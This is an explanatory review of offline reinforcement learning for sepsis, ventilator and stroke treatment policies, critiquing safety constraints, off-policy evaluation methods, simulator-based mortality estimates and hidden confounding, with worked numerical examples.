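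A 2026 study of dosing for two anaesthetics, propofol and ketamine, used a hard projection, which moves a forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one. The system abstained 7.3% of the time. Projection always satisfies the written limit, but may do little for the patient. Under Festor and colleagues' second rule, a vasopressor dose of 0.70 for a patient with high blood pressure would become 0.65, still a very large dose for someone who may need none. Abstaining and leaving the decision to a doctor would be safer in such cases.

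### Who chooses the numbers, and when good care breaks them

Every limit of this kind involves a threshold and a budget or penalty for crossing it. Yan and colleagues took their oxygen threshold from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines and their urine threshold from international guidance on kidney injury. The main text of their paper gives no figure for the budget. A guideline can define low urine output, but it does not specify how many patients may stay below that level, or for how long, in return for better survival. In most of these studies, the developers made that judgement. The thresholds are also open to dispute. Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of blood pressures because doctors have no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure.

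Clinicians sometimes break such limits on purpose. In Festor and colleagues' data, the patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill, with lower SOFA scores and lactate, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Others may have been close to death and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. After bleeding around the brain, doctors may raise blood pressure well above normal to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. A filter that enforced the limit on vasopressors would block this treatment, and the records often omit the reason for it.

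Two sensible limits can also conflict. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to give dangerous amounts of fluid to patients with low urine output, and OGSRL's urine limit creates an incentive for a policy to do the same. A limit on accumulated fluid would counteract this, but would make the urine limit harder to meet. The oxygen limit depends partly on things the policy doesn't control. OGSRL chooses only fluid and vasopressor doses, while saturation also depends on the ventilator and the oxygen the patient breathes, so some violations occur in windows that no choice of dose could have made safe.

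A budget can be impossible to meet because some breaches happen under any treatment. If 30% of patients arrive with failing kidneys and will have at least four windows of low urine output whatever the treatment, the average will be at least 1.2 windows per patient, and no policy can meet a budget of 1. Brahmanage and Kumar assume that the budget is at least the lowest achievable average. Satija and colleagues suggest that, for fixed numerical limits, the algorithm should report "no solution found" when the records cannot support a guarantee. This is safer than getting as close to the budget as possible. In the example of the strong and mild treatments, a program that did that with a budget of 0.4 would give everyone the mild treatment. The policy would still be over budget, and ten more patients in every hundred would die than with the strong treatment.

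## What the region and the budget each did in a sepsis experiment

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III to test OGSRL's two limits, which are the guardian's region and the safety budgets for oxygen saturation and urine output. They trained policies with both limits, with only one, and with neither.

### The experiment

The policies set continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor based on the thirteen state variables, with 1/SOFA as the reward. They are trained on simulated patients, whose next state comes from the nearest-neighbour patient model. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time randomly splitting the stays into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

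Yan and colleagues trained four policies on simulated patients. Two used constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps and keeps its expected costs within set budgets. The other two used a similar algorithm without budgets. For comparison, they also trained CQL with and without the region. CQL learns directly from the recorded decisions, so they used the patient model only to score it.

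*Concordance* is the share of recorded windows in which the policy's doses are within a set distance of the clinician's. Among windows with oxygen saturation or urine output below its safety limit, *intensification* is the share in which the policy recommends more treatment. For *estimated mortality*, the program simulates treatment under the policy from a real test patient's state and counts how many simulated patients reach a "dead" state before the simulation ends. Yan and colleagues also measured how much doses change from one window to the next, and the last column of the table gives this change for fluid as a multiple of the clinicians' own.

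| Policy | Concordance | Intensification | Estimated mortality | Change in fluid dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, no limits | 0.00004 | 2.5% | none | 258 |
| Simulated patients, budget only | 0.00004 | 49.6% | none | 76 |
| Simulated patients, region only | 0.571 | 36.9% | 2.32% | 1.5 |
| Simulated patients, region and budget | 0.549 | 44.8% | 1.38% | 1.0 |
| CQL | 0.789 | 13.0% | 4.86% | 0.8 |
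| CQL with the region | 0.909 | 30.5% | 5.53% | 0.2 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% | 1 |

### Without the region

The policies trained on simulated patients without the region were useless. A concordance of 0.00004 means about three matches in a test set of at most 75,700 windows. The policy with no limits changed fluid doses 258 times as much as clinicians did. If the clinicians' average change of 648 is in millilitres, the policy's doses changed by an average of about 167 litres every four hours. Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality for either policy because the simulated courses were too unstable.

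A nearest-neighbour model always finds some neighbours, however far away they are. For a patient given 100 litres of fluid, it would find the patients who received the largest recorded doses and predict a result similar to theirs, without indicating that the dose is impossible.

The same weakness can produce errors that are harder to notice. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes sepsis policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no equally ill patients who went untreated, so the program estimated that a rarely tried option might work better. In a nearest-neighbour model, the closest untreated cases would be less ill patients, which would make the forecast too optimistic. A well-drawn region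 would exclude both minimal treatment for these patients and the 100 litres.

The policy with only a safety budget matched clinicians just as rarely, and its fluid doses still changed 76 times as much as theirs. Yet Yan and colleagues report that this policy reduced the number of windows with unsafe oxygen or urine levels. A policy can meet a safety budget with impossible doses if the patient model predicts good measurements after them.

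A much simpler rule, capping doses at the largest ones recorded, might have achieved part of the region's effect. Hospitals would need some such limit anyway, since none would let a program prescribe 100 litres of fluid, but Yan and colleagues report no comparison with a policy capped this way. The experiment therefore shows that this way of learning needs some restriction to recorded practice, but not how much was gained by checking the state and the treatment together.

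Yan and colleagues also plotted the simulated patients' states using t-SNE, which reduces many variables to two. With the region, the states stayed close to those in the records, and without it many were far away. But t-SNE preserves neighbours much better than distances, so the plots cannot show how often patients left the region. The preprint doesn't report that frequency, although the guardian is meant to limit it.

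### What the budget added

Estimated mortality was 2.32% with the region alone and 1.38% with both the region and the budget, a difference of about twice the standard deviation between runs. The two policies also differed in how the program enforced the region. The policy without a budget lost a large amount of reward whenever it left the region, whereas the full method limited the expected number of visits outside it. Either the budget or the change in enforcement could explain the lower estimate.

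The budget made almost no difference to urine output, one of the two measurements it is supposed to protect. With the region alone, there were 19.0% fewer windows with low urine output than under standard care, and adding the budget changed this to 19.6%.

For oxygen, the full method reduced the number of unsafe windows by 49.8%. CQL with the region reduced it by 59.4%, although it agreed with clinicians in 91% of recorded windows. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor in the other 9% seem unlikely to prevent more than half of all low oxygen readings. The patient model may account for some of the reduction. If it averages the neighbours' next measurements, five neighbours with saturations of 88, 95, 96, 97 and 97% produce a forecast of 94.6%, and the one unsafe reading disappears. A policy that treated patients exactly as clinicians did could then appear to improve their oxygen levels.

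Intensification scores don't help much in judging the budget. The policy with only a budget had the highest score, 49.6%, but it almost never matched a clinician. If "more treatment" means a higher dose than in the previous window, a policy that chose doses at random would increase a given drug about half the time. Yan and colleagues give no score for clinicians, so readers can't tell whether the full method's 44.8% is better than usual care. More treatment also isn't always appropriate, because extra fluid can collect in the lungs and lower oxygen saturation further.

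### Closer to clinicians, smaller estimated gain

Adding the region to CQL raised concordance from 0.789 to 0.909 but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, which removed almost half of CQL's estimated advantage over clinicians. Adding it to a variant of CQL from Nambiar and colleagues' study raised estimated mortality from 4.81% to 5.17% and left concordance at 0.827. The table in Yan and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that methods with the guardian did better on every measure.

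The region may have excluded treatments that would have saved lives. Or it may have excluded treatments whose benefits the patient model overestimated, in which case 5.53% is the more accurate estimate and the 4.86% estimate made CQL look better than it was. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the same kind of model produced both estimates.

Among the four policies with the region, estimated mortality falls from 5.53% to 5.17%, 2.32% and 1.38% as concordance falls from 0.909 to 0.827, 0.571 and 0.549. We would expect this if clinicians' treatment leaves much room for improvement, since a policy has to depart from it to do better. But a policy that departs further also relies more on the model's forecasts for treatments its patients did not receive, and the two lowest estimates are for the two policies trained on simulated patients.

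Concordance also depends on how close two treatments must be to count as the same, and the preprint states neither this threshold nor how the two doses are scaled. Suppose a clinician gives 500 millilitres of fluid and 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute of vasopressor, and the policy recommends 450 and 0.6. In these units, the distance between the treatments is about 50, nearly all of it from the fluid. With a threshold of 100, they would match despite the sixfold difference in vasopressor. If each dose were scaled by its usual range, they might not match.

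High concordance may hide important differences. In the table, CQL with the region matched clinicians in 91% of windows, yet its fluid doses changed less than a quarter as much as theirs. Either the threshold for a match was generous, or the policy missed the occasional large doses, which account for most of the change in clinicians' treatment and may be the most important decisions.

*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) names the lack of standard evaluation measures as a major problem in the field. For example, Wanjari's 68.7% concordance for IQL was based on 25 fixed combinations of doses, so it cannot be compared with the 54.9% here.

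### The 78% reduction in deaths

Yan and colleagues' main claim is that the full method reduced estimated mortality by 78% and increased reward by 51% compared with clinicians. Both figures appear in the preprint and the published NeurIPS abstract. The 78% is the relative drop from 6.32% under clinicians to 1.38% under the method. Taken literally, this result means that better doses of two drugs would prevent about 49 deaths per 1,000 patients.

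All the deaths under the learned policy are simulated, and the policy was trained on the same kind of model that scored it. The estimated gain can therefore be large even if the policy is no better. Suppose that clinicians gave ten different doses to patients in the same state, 100 patients for each dose, and that true mortality is 6% whatever the dose. Some groups will do better than others by chance, and mortality in the luckiest group will be about 2.7% on average. A program that learns from these patients will choose that group's dose, and if the same patients are used to score the choice, mortality will appear to fall by more than half. With new patients, the estimate would return to about 6%. The region does not prevent this error, because all ten doses are ones that clinicians often gave.

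Holding back some patients for testing would normally expose such luck. The preprint is inconsistent about whether Yan and colleagues did this for the patient model. They write that they fitted the model to the training data, but when describing the evaluation, they write that it learned from the complete dataset. If the second description is right, the model already contains the test patients' records, and whenever the policy gives a test patient the same treatment as the clinician did, the closest match in the database may be that same patient.

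Even without this overlap, a learned model can misjudge a new policy. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that such estimates are biased because patients reach states at different rates under the new policy than under the clinicians' policy. *Medical world models* (2026) similarly warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias when it is wrong, and calls for tests on new patients.

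Other researchers have also scored policies with learned models. Tumay and colleagues evaluated their heart-pump policy with a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how a patient's circulation will respond. Such a score is more informative when the model is fitted to patients whose data were not used for training. Yan and colleagues could have trained the policy on one model and scored it on a second, fitted only to held-back patients. Chance patterns among the training patients would then seldom recur among the held-back ones. A second model would not remove errors that affect both groups, such as those caused by information missing from the records.

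The preprint does not explain how Yan and colleagues obtained the 6.32% mortality for standard care. If they counted deaths in the records, they compared real deaths with simulated ones, and any tendency of the model to predict too few deaths would favour every learned policy. This effect does not seem large, because CQL with the region, the policy closest to a copy of the clinicians in the experiment, had an estimated mortality of 5.53%. Even against this figure, 1.38% would be a 75% reduction. The baseline therefore matters less than whether the model is reliable for the policies trained on it.

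Neither figure measures the mortality that matters most to patients. The 6.32% rate covers only the twenty windows around the onset of sepsis, or about three days. That is probably why it is so much lower than the 22.5% mortality in the AI Clinician's data, which came from the same database. A policy that postponed deaths until the following week would score the same as one that prevented them. The preprint also does not define the "dead" state, and none of the thirteen state variables records death.

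Across the five runs, one standard deviation either side of 1.38% gives a reduction of between 71% and 86%. This range reflects only different splits of the data and different training runs. The results can agree closely and still be wrong if the patient model has the same error in all five runs.

Yan and colleagues do not report a score for a policy that gives no fluid or vasopressor, which would have been a useful check. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that the evaluation methods researchers used to justify learned policies have sometimes also given this "zero-drug" policy a high estimated value relative to current practice. If it had also scored well here, the estimate for OGSRL would have been little evidence that its policy was good.

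The 51% increase in reward has its own weaknesses. Yan and colleagues write that the program calculates the SOFA score from the simulated patient's state, but a full score requires a platelet count and blood pressure, and neither is among the thirteen variables. Total reward also grows with the number of windows. If the clinicians' total comes from recorded stays that average fifteen windows, while simulated patients continue for twenty, the policy's total would be a third higher even if no patient's condition improved.

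The concordance results are more reliable because they compare the policy's doses with doses that clinicians gave, which requires no forecast. They support the claim that the region brought policies trained on simulated patients back to recognisable treatment, and that a safety budget alone did not. The exact values would change with the distance threshold, but no sensible threshold would make swings of many litres look like clinicians' treatment. The 78% reduction and the claim that the budget saves further lives both depend entirely on the patient model. A policy that disagrees with clinicians in 45% of windows could be much better or somewhat worse than they are, and this experiment does not show which.

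## How far from clinicians a policy's value can still be measured

Testing a policy on simulated patients can make it look far better than it is. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 came instead from a form of *importance sampling*, which uses the recorded outcomes of real patients whose clinicians treated them as the new policy would have.

The matching patients are not a fair sample, because clinicians give some treatments more often than others. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each patient a weight. The weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy, divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy:

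w = [ π(a₀ | s₀) / π_β(a₀ | s₀) ] × [ π(a₁ | s₁) / π_β(a₁ | s₁) ] × …

The probability of a whole course also depends on how the patient responds, which nobody knows exactly. But the method assumes that a patient in a given state responds to a given treatment in the same way whoever chose it, so the response probabilities cancel out and no patient model is needed. The estimated value is the average of w × G over all patients, where G is a patient's total reward.

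In the two-step example, the best policy gives B, then D in the good state and C in the bad one. Of 1,000 patients, 28 got B and then D in the good state, and 48 got B and then C in the bad state. Clinicians choose B and D 20% of the time each, so each of the 28 has a weight of 1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 25. Each of the 48 has a weight of 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25, and the other 924 patients have a weight of zero.

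Only 58% of the 76 matching patients survive, compared with 61.8% of all patients, so someone comparing these two rates would reject the best policy. The rate among matching patients is low because 48 of the 76 were in the bad state, whereas 70% of patients reach the good state after B. Weighting the 28 patients in the good state by 25 each and the 48 in the bad state by 6.25 each gives totals of 700 and 300, which restores the 70% proportion. The estimate becomes 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%, which is the policy's true survival rate.

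It is also imprecise, because 28 people supply most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 19,375, or about 52, as if only 52 of the 1,000 patients counted. One more death among the 28 would lower the estimate by 2.5 points. The estimate also depends on how many patients happen to match, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 100%.

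The program could also learn from the 80 patients who started with A and then got D in the good state. Importance sampling excludes them because a patient's whole course of treatment has to match the policy. The same records can therefore be enough to find a good policy but too few to confirm that it is good.

### How quickly the matching patients run out

Suppose a policy always picks one treatment in each state, and clinicians chose the same one 80% of the time. Over 18 decisions, the treatment would match the policy every time for 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients, which is nine people in a test set of 500. For 10% of patients to match, the policy would have to agree with clinicians on 88% of decisions. OGSRL's policy agreed on 54.9%. At that rate, about two patients in 100,000 would match over 18 decisions, and its test set had fewer than 4,000 patients.

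These figures assume that agreement in one window is independent of agreement in the next. In practice, agreement tends to persist, so more patients match than the figures indicate. Patients with short records also match more easily, so in a small sample the estimate may depend mostly on people who recovered or died quickly.

The sum in the conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty, which grows from 0 as a policy departs from the clinicians', gives a more general measure of how far a policy can go. If that sum, d, is the same in every state, the share of patients that remains after H decisions is about

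1 / (1 + d)^H

If 20% of patients received a treatment, a policy that always gives it has a d of 4. Following that policy for one decision leaves 20% of the patients, and following it for two leaves 4%. To keep 10% over 18 decisions, d has to be about 0.14 at each one. A policy could then raise the treatment's share from 20% to about 35% at every decision. Alternatively, it could give the treatment to everyone at one decision and copy clinicians at the other 17, which would keep 20%.

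A common rule of thumb is to keep an effective sample size of 10%, but for 500 patients that is only 50 people. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots in stroke patients, a CQL policy had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 980 trillion.

That weight also implies that the estimated probabilities of some treatments clinicians gave were far too small. If the clinicians' probabilities are correct, the weights should average about 1. An effective sample size of 93.6 means that the total weight was at least √93.6 times the largest weight. If both figures describe the same set of weights, the average was therefore at least 200 billion.

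Rare treatments make such errors likely. In the 95-decision example, the true rate of decreases could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the right weight for a patient who got one could be anywhere from 11 to 100 after a single decision. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated probabilities can make the estimated value highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. Correcting the calibration does not necessarily help. When Luo and colleagues corrected it on sepsis records in *Position*, their critique of research in this field, more probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1 and the largest weights grew.

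### Other ways to estimate a policy's value

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier. If 36 patients instead of 28 had happened to get B and then D in the good state, with the same survival rate, the ordinary estimate would rise from 75% to 93%, but the weighted one only to 77.5%. For the original 1,000 patients, the weighted estimate's 95% interval runs from about 65% to 85%, roughly what 52 patients with equal weights would give. The weighted estimate has some bias when few patients match. With a single matching patient, it equals that patient's outcome, whatever the weight.

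*Fitted Q-evaluation*, the method in the ECMO study, trains its Q-function for the new policy by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

This is like Q-learning without the maximum. It can use patients who match for only part of their course, including the 80 who started with A. In the two-step example, a simple table of values fitted this way would give an interval of about 70% to 80%, half as wide as with weighted importance sampling. But the method depends on the state containing everything from the past that matters. Where clinicians never tried a treatment, it also relies on the network's extrapolation, as the learning program did.

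A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a fitted Q-function and uses matching patients to correct it. For each patient, the program works backwards from the last window:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t [ r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here w_t is the weight for one decision, and the bracket is the error in the Q-function's prediction of what happened. If the network predicted that D saved 97% of patients in the good state, fitted Q-evaluation would give 79.9%. The 28 matching patients, of whom 90% survived, bring the doubly robust estimate back to 75%. This estimate is right on average if either the Q-function or the clinicians' probabilities are right. If both are wrong, a large weight can multiply a small error in Q.

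None of these methods can make up for a lack of patients who received a given treatment. The next table adds treatment E, which no patient received. It would save 50% of patients in the good state, but the network estimates 97%.

| Estimate | Policy with D in the good state | Policy with E in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 75% | 12% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 75% | 40% |
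| Fitted Q-evaluation | 75% | 79.9% |
| Doubly robust | 75% | 79.9% |
| True survival | 75% | 47% |

For the policy with E, the only matching patients are the 48 in the bad state, and 70% of the policy's patients are missing. This shows up in the total weight, which is 300 when it should be about 1,000, but not in the effective sample size, which is 48, almost the same as for the policy with D.

Resampling the patients would not reveal the gap either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 10,000 resamples of 6,928 patients to calculate a confidence interval for its policy's advantage over clinicians. Such an interval reflects how much the result varies with which patients are drawn from the test set, so it cannot account for a kind of patient who is absent from that set.

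Many researchers therefore compare two methods. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment using simulated patients, argues that weighting is unstable far from clinicians' practice and that simulation depends on an accurate patient model. It treats agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable when the methods have different weaknesses, but fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimate use the same Q-function, so they can share its errors. In the table, they give the same value for E, and both are wrong by 33 points.

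Capping the weights brings the doubly robust estimate even closer to the Q-function's, because the two would be equal if every weight were zero. The stroke study capped its weights at 10 and required the two estimates to differ by no more than 0.02. With its standard reward they differed by 0.055, so the policy failed the check even though capping had made it easier to pass.

### When random doses beat doctors

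Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They compared learned policies with an imitation model and simple baselines, such as random doses, under three reward rules. The table below shows some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, a warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. Values closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39.

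| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, with resampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| Imitation | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

Random doses scored higher than the clinicians, CQL and implicit Q-learning under weighted importance sampling. With resampling, they scored level with the clinicians. Three other policies, two of them simple baselines, scored exactly −4.58 before resampling, which suggests the same few patients may have determined all three scores.

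The doubly robust estimates are even harder to believe, because they put every policy, including the imitation model, far above the clinicians. Pei and colleagues' imitation model, by contrast, scored far below clinicians. Scoring an imitation model and a random policy takes little effort, and an estimator that gets either badly wrong is unlikely to be accurate for a learned policy.

The best policy also depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning was most often best with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL with the survival reward. With a reward based on the SOFA score, imitation was best more often than any learned policy. With the survival and SOFA rewards, the fitted Q-function had its largest errors where its estimates were high, probably because it predicted deaths poorly.

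Luo and colleagues found that CQL beat imitation on nearly every measure in one of twelve subgroups of patients. These patients' risk of death fell quickly and fluctuated a great deal. But when doctors choose a treatment, they don't yet know how fast a patient's risk will fall.

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) found the same sensitivity to the reward in ventilator settings for COVID-19. The researchers trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions and evaluated 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 performed well. They then changed how much the evaluation reward counted short-term improvement relative to final outcomes such as survival. With the new weightings, 44% of the 17,182 policies no longer performed well.

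Testing so many policies on so few patients also tends to make the highest-scoring policy look better than it is. If 1,000 policies were all exactly as good as the clinicians, and each estimate had an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 16 points above the clinicians on average. The real effect is smaller because estimates from the same patients are not independent, but the chosen policy still needs testing on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

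### Changing treatment in only two states

Letting a policy change very few decisions is one way to keep its value measurable. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied loop diuretics, which make the kidneys remove more salt and water. Doctors use these drugs when fluid collects in the lungs, but disagree about when to start and stop them. The policy made one yes-or-no decision a day, for up to eight days, for patients at a Michigan hospital who needed extra oxygen. Lee and colleagues trained it on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

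Patients' days were sorted into 60 states. In 36 of them, the drug seemed to make little difference, so the policy left the decision to clinicians. In 22 others, it recommended the clinicians' majority choice. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended the drug while clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

When the policy leaves a decision to clinicians, that day's weight stays at exactly 1. The policy changed the recorded treatment on about 7% of the days in the test set. If those days were spread independently, about 55% of eight-day stays would have no changed days. The effective sample size was 3,168, or 47% of the stays. When Lee and colleagues removed the rule about leaving decisions to clinicians, the program could still learn policies from the records, but each kept less than 10% of the validation patients, so the researchers could not reliably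 evaluate any of the policies.

For all test patients, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through at least one of the two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction with an interval of 0.4 to 2.8 points and an effective sample size of 550. These reductions amount to about 35 deaths in the whole test set and 34 in the smaller group, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the smaller group.

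The larger reduction is hard to interpret because whether a patient reaches one of the two states depends partly on earlier treatment, so different patients would reach them under the new policy. The policy also changed some other decisions in the same stays, and clinicians may have withheld the drug for reasons missing from the records.

Lee and colleagues also report that the estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy matched the true rate of 6.2%, and take this as a sign that their 60 states describe clinicians' behaviour well. But the effective sample size for that estimate was 6,805, the full number of stays, so every weight was equal and the estimate could only reproduce the recorded rate. Finding similar improvements with three other estimation methods is better evidence, although all four methods depend on the same records and choice of variables.

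### Simulators with known answers

For a policy further from clinicians' practice, simulation may be the only way to estimate its value, and what the estimate means depends on which model simulates the patients. *ClinSDT* (2026) scores sepsis policies by the predicted fall in a measure of illness severity over ten steps, and reports 8.75 for its own policy against 2.94 for the best competing method. But each method used its own learned model to predict how patients would respond, so a policy could score higher just because its model was too optimistic. The paper notes that the scores are not on a shared scale.

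*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a common simulator for all policies. Its sepsis model combines simplified equations of the body's responses with a neural network trained on MIMIC-III. The simulated patient has six physiological variables and three treatments, and time runs continuously instead of in four-hour windows. The reward is based on the SOFA score, and blood lactate is a separate safety measure. Offline methods, including CQL and a version with a guardian, learn from a fixed set of simulated records. The researchers then run the finished policies on simulated patients and observe the results directly.

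The same arrangement lets researchers test estimators in a way that hospital records cannot. They can generate 5,000 courses of treatment, estimate a new policy's value from those courses alone, and then run the policy to find its true value. They can repeat the test with policies further and further from the one that produced the data, and see where each estimator becomes inaccurate. They can also check whether a method still finds good policies with fewer records, or when treatment changes at irregular times.

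An estimator that fails such a test is unlikely to work on hospital records, because the simulator can record every variable that affects treatment and the exact probability of each treatment is available. Success is weaker evidence, because real clinicians respond to unrecorded factors and may vary their treatments less than the policy that generates the simulated records.

A simulator also cannot establish how real patients would respond to treatments that clinicians have not tried. Wang and colleagues fit some of their models to a single patient's record, which contains one course of treatment. These models predict the response to any other dose from their equations and from what the network learned from that one course. Running a policy in the simulator gives its exact value for the simulated patients, but if the policy uses doses far outside the records, that value depends mainly on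 assumptions that cannot be tested against the records.

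## When beating the clinicians is an artefact of who was treated

The usual ways of estimating a policy's value from hospital records assume that patients in the same recorded state were alike, whichever treatment they got. But these patients often differed in ways that doctors noticed by looking at them or talking to them, and that never reached the database. If an unrecorded difference affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, it distorts the comparison between treatments, a problem called *confounding*.

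Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, but the record does not show which. A drug adds 5 percentage points to every patient's chance of survival. Clinicians can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 80% of those patients and 20% of the others.

| Patients | Got the drug | Survived with it | Did not get it | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
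| Mildly ill | 100 | 95% | 400 | 90% |
| Severely ill | 400 | 55% | 100 | 50% |
| All, as in the record | 500 | 63% | 500 | 82% |

The drug helps both groups but appears harmful in the last row, which is the only data a learning program has. The program would stop the drug and predict 82% survival, compared with 72.5% under the clinicians. Survival would actually fall to 70%, which means 25 more deaths per thousand patients. Giving everyone the drug would have raised survival to 75%.

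Staying close to clinicians' practice does not prevent this mistake. Each choice has 500 cases, so SPIBB could move all the probability to stopping the drug, and the guardian would accept either choice. SPIBB's guarantee does not apply, because its proof assumes that the outcome depends only on the recorded state and the treatment. CQL would limit the change but not prevent it. With the penalty weight of 8 that held treatment D to 30% of patients in the two-step example, CQL would still cut the drug's share here from 50% to 20%, because the drug's false disadvantage of 19 points is larger than D's true advantage of 10. Limiting departures from clinicians' practice reduces the harm only by changing fewer patients' treatment.

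Off-policy evaluation would not reveal the mistake either. The effective sample size for stopping the drug is 500, which is ample. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimate all give 82%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 85%. A hundred times as many records would narrow the interval to between 81.7% and 82.3%, still far from the true 70%.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors withhold a useless drug from patients they expect to die regardless of treatment, the drug will seem to save lives.

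### Two explanations for the same records

The same 1,000 records would also fit a world with no hidden severity, in which the drug really does lower survival from 82% to 63%. The best policy would then be to stop the drug, whereas in the original example it is to give the drug to everyone. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, use a similar pair of worlds to show why more data cannot settle which one is real. They call this kind of uncertainty *delphic* and distinguish it from uncertainty due to chance or too few patients.

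Pace and colleagues train several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about the hidden factor. Their method then measures how much the models' estimates of each treatment's value vary, and subtracts a multiple of that variance during CQL training. They report that this improved learning in a sepsis simulation and on health records.

Even with this method, however, the program would still stop the drug. Survival without the drug is 82% in one world and 70% in the other, and survival with it is 63% or 75%. Both pairs differ by 12 points, so both choices get the same penalty and their ranking doesn't change. The penalty can change a decision only if the hidden factor makes one treatment's value more uncertain than another's. The penalty also depends on the researchers having trained a wide enough range of models.

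Riachi and colleagues describe a direct test of whether limiting a policy to clinicians' treatments prevents such errors. Oberst and Sontag (2019) used a sepsis simulator, hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program, and let the policy choose only treatments that appeared in the data. Because the simulator could also show how patients would have fared under the policy, they could see that its estimated value was too high.

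### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Recorded information can also bias the results if the analysis does not fully adjust for it. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee studied clot-preventing drugs and statins in a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy used 421 variables to choose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

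The outcome was the score on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by 6 and reversed its sign to make the reward, so one step on the scale changes the reward by 0.167. The standard reward also subtracted 0.3 for death and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1.

With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the CQL policy scored 0.0069 higher than the physicians (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Leaving aside the extra points for death and good recovery, the average gains were 4% and 6% of one step, and researchers usually treat one full step as the smallest difference that matters to a patient. Even before any correction, the gains were statistically significant but too small to matter much to a typical patient.

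Rhee attributes the gain to *reward-embedded confounding*, which arises when a fixed reward rule reflects how ill patients were at the start. A patient with a severe stroke will usually score badly whatever the treatment. Since severely ill patients get different drugs from milder cases, the program may rate a drug highly because milder cases received it.

To remove this effect, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's score from 743 variables that excluded treatment. It explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The adjusted reward depends on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 gives a reward of +0.167, while a patient predicted to score 1 who ends at 1 gives a reward of 0. Without the adjustment, the second patient would give the higher reward. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

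| Reward for the three-month outcome | No penalty for early worsening | Penalty as recorded | Penalty adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | not reported |
| Adjusted for severity at admission | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

With both parts adjusted, the gain is 0.0025 (p = 0.291), equivalent to three in 200 patients improving by one step. Among the 35,744 patients with a one-year score, adjustment reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The adjustment can remove some real benefit, because the variables that predict outcomes also partly predict which drugs doctors choose. Rhee estimates it removes at most 27% of the benefit. Allowing for the full 27% would raise the 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still under 3% of a step.

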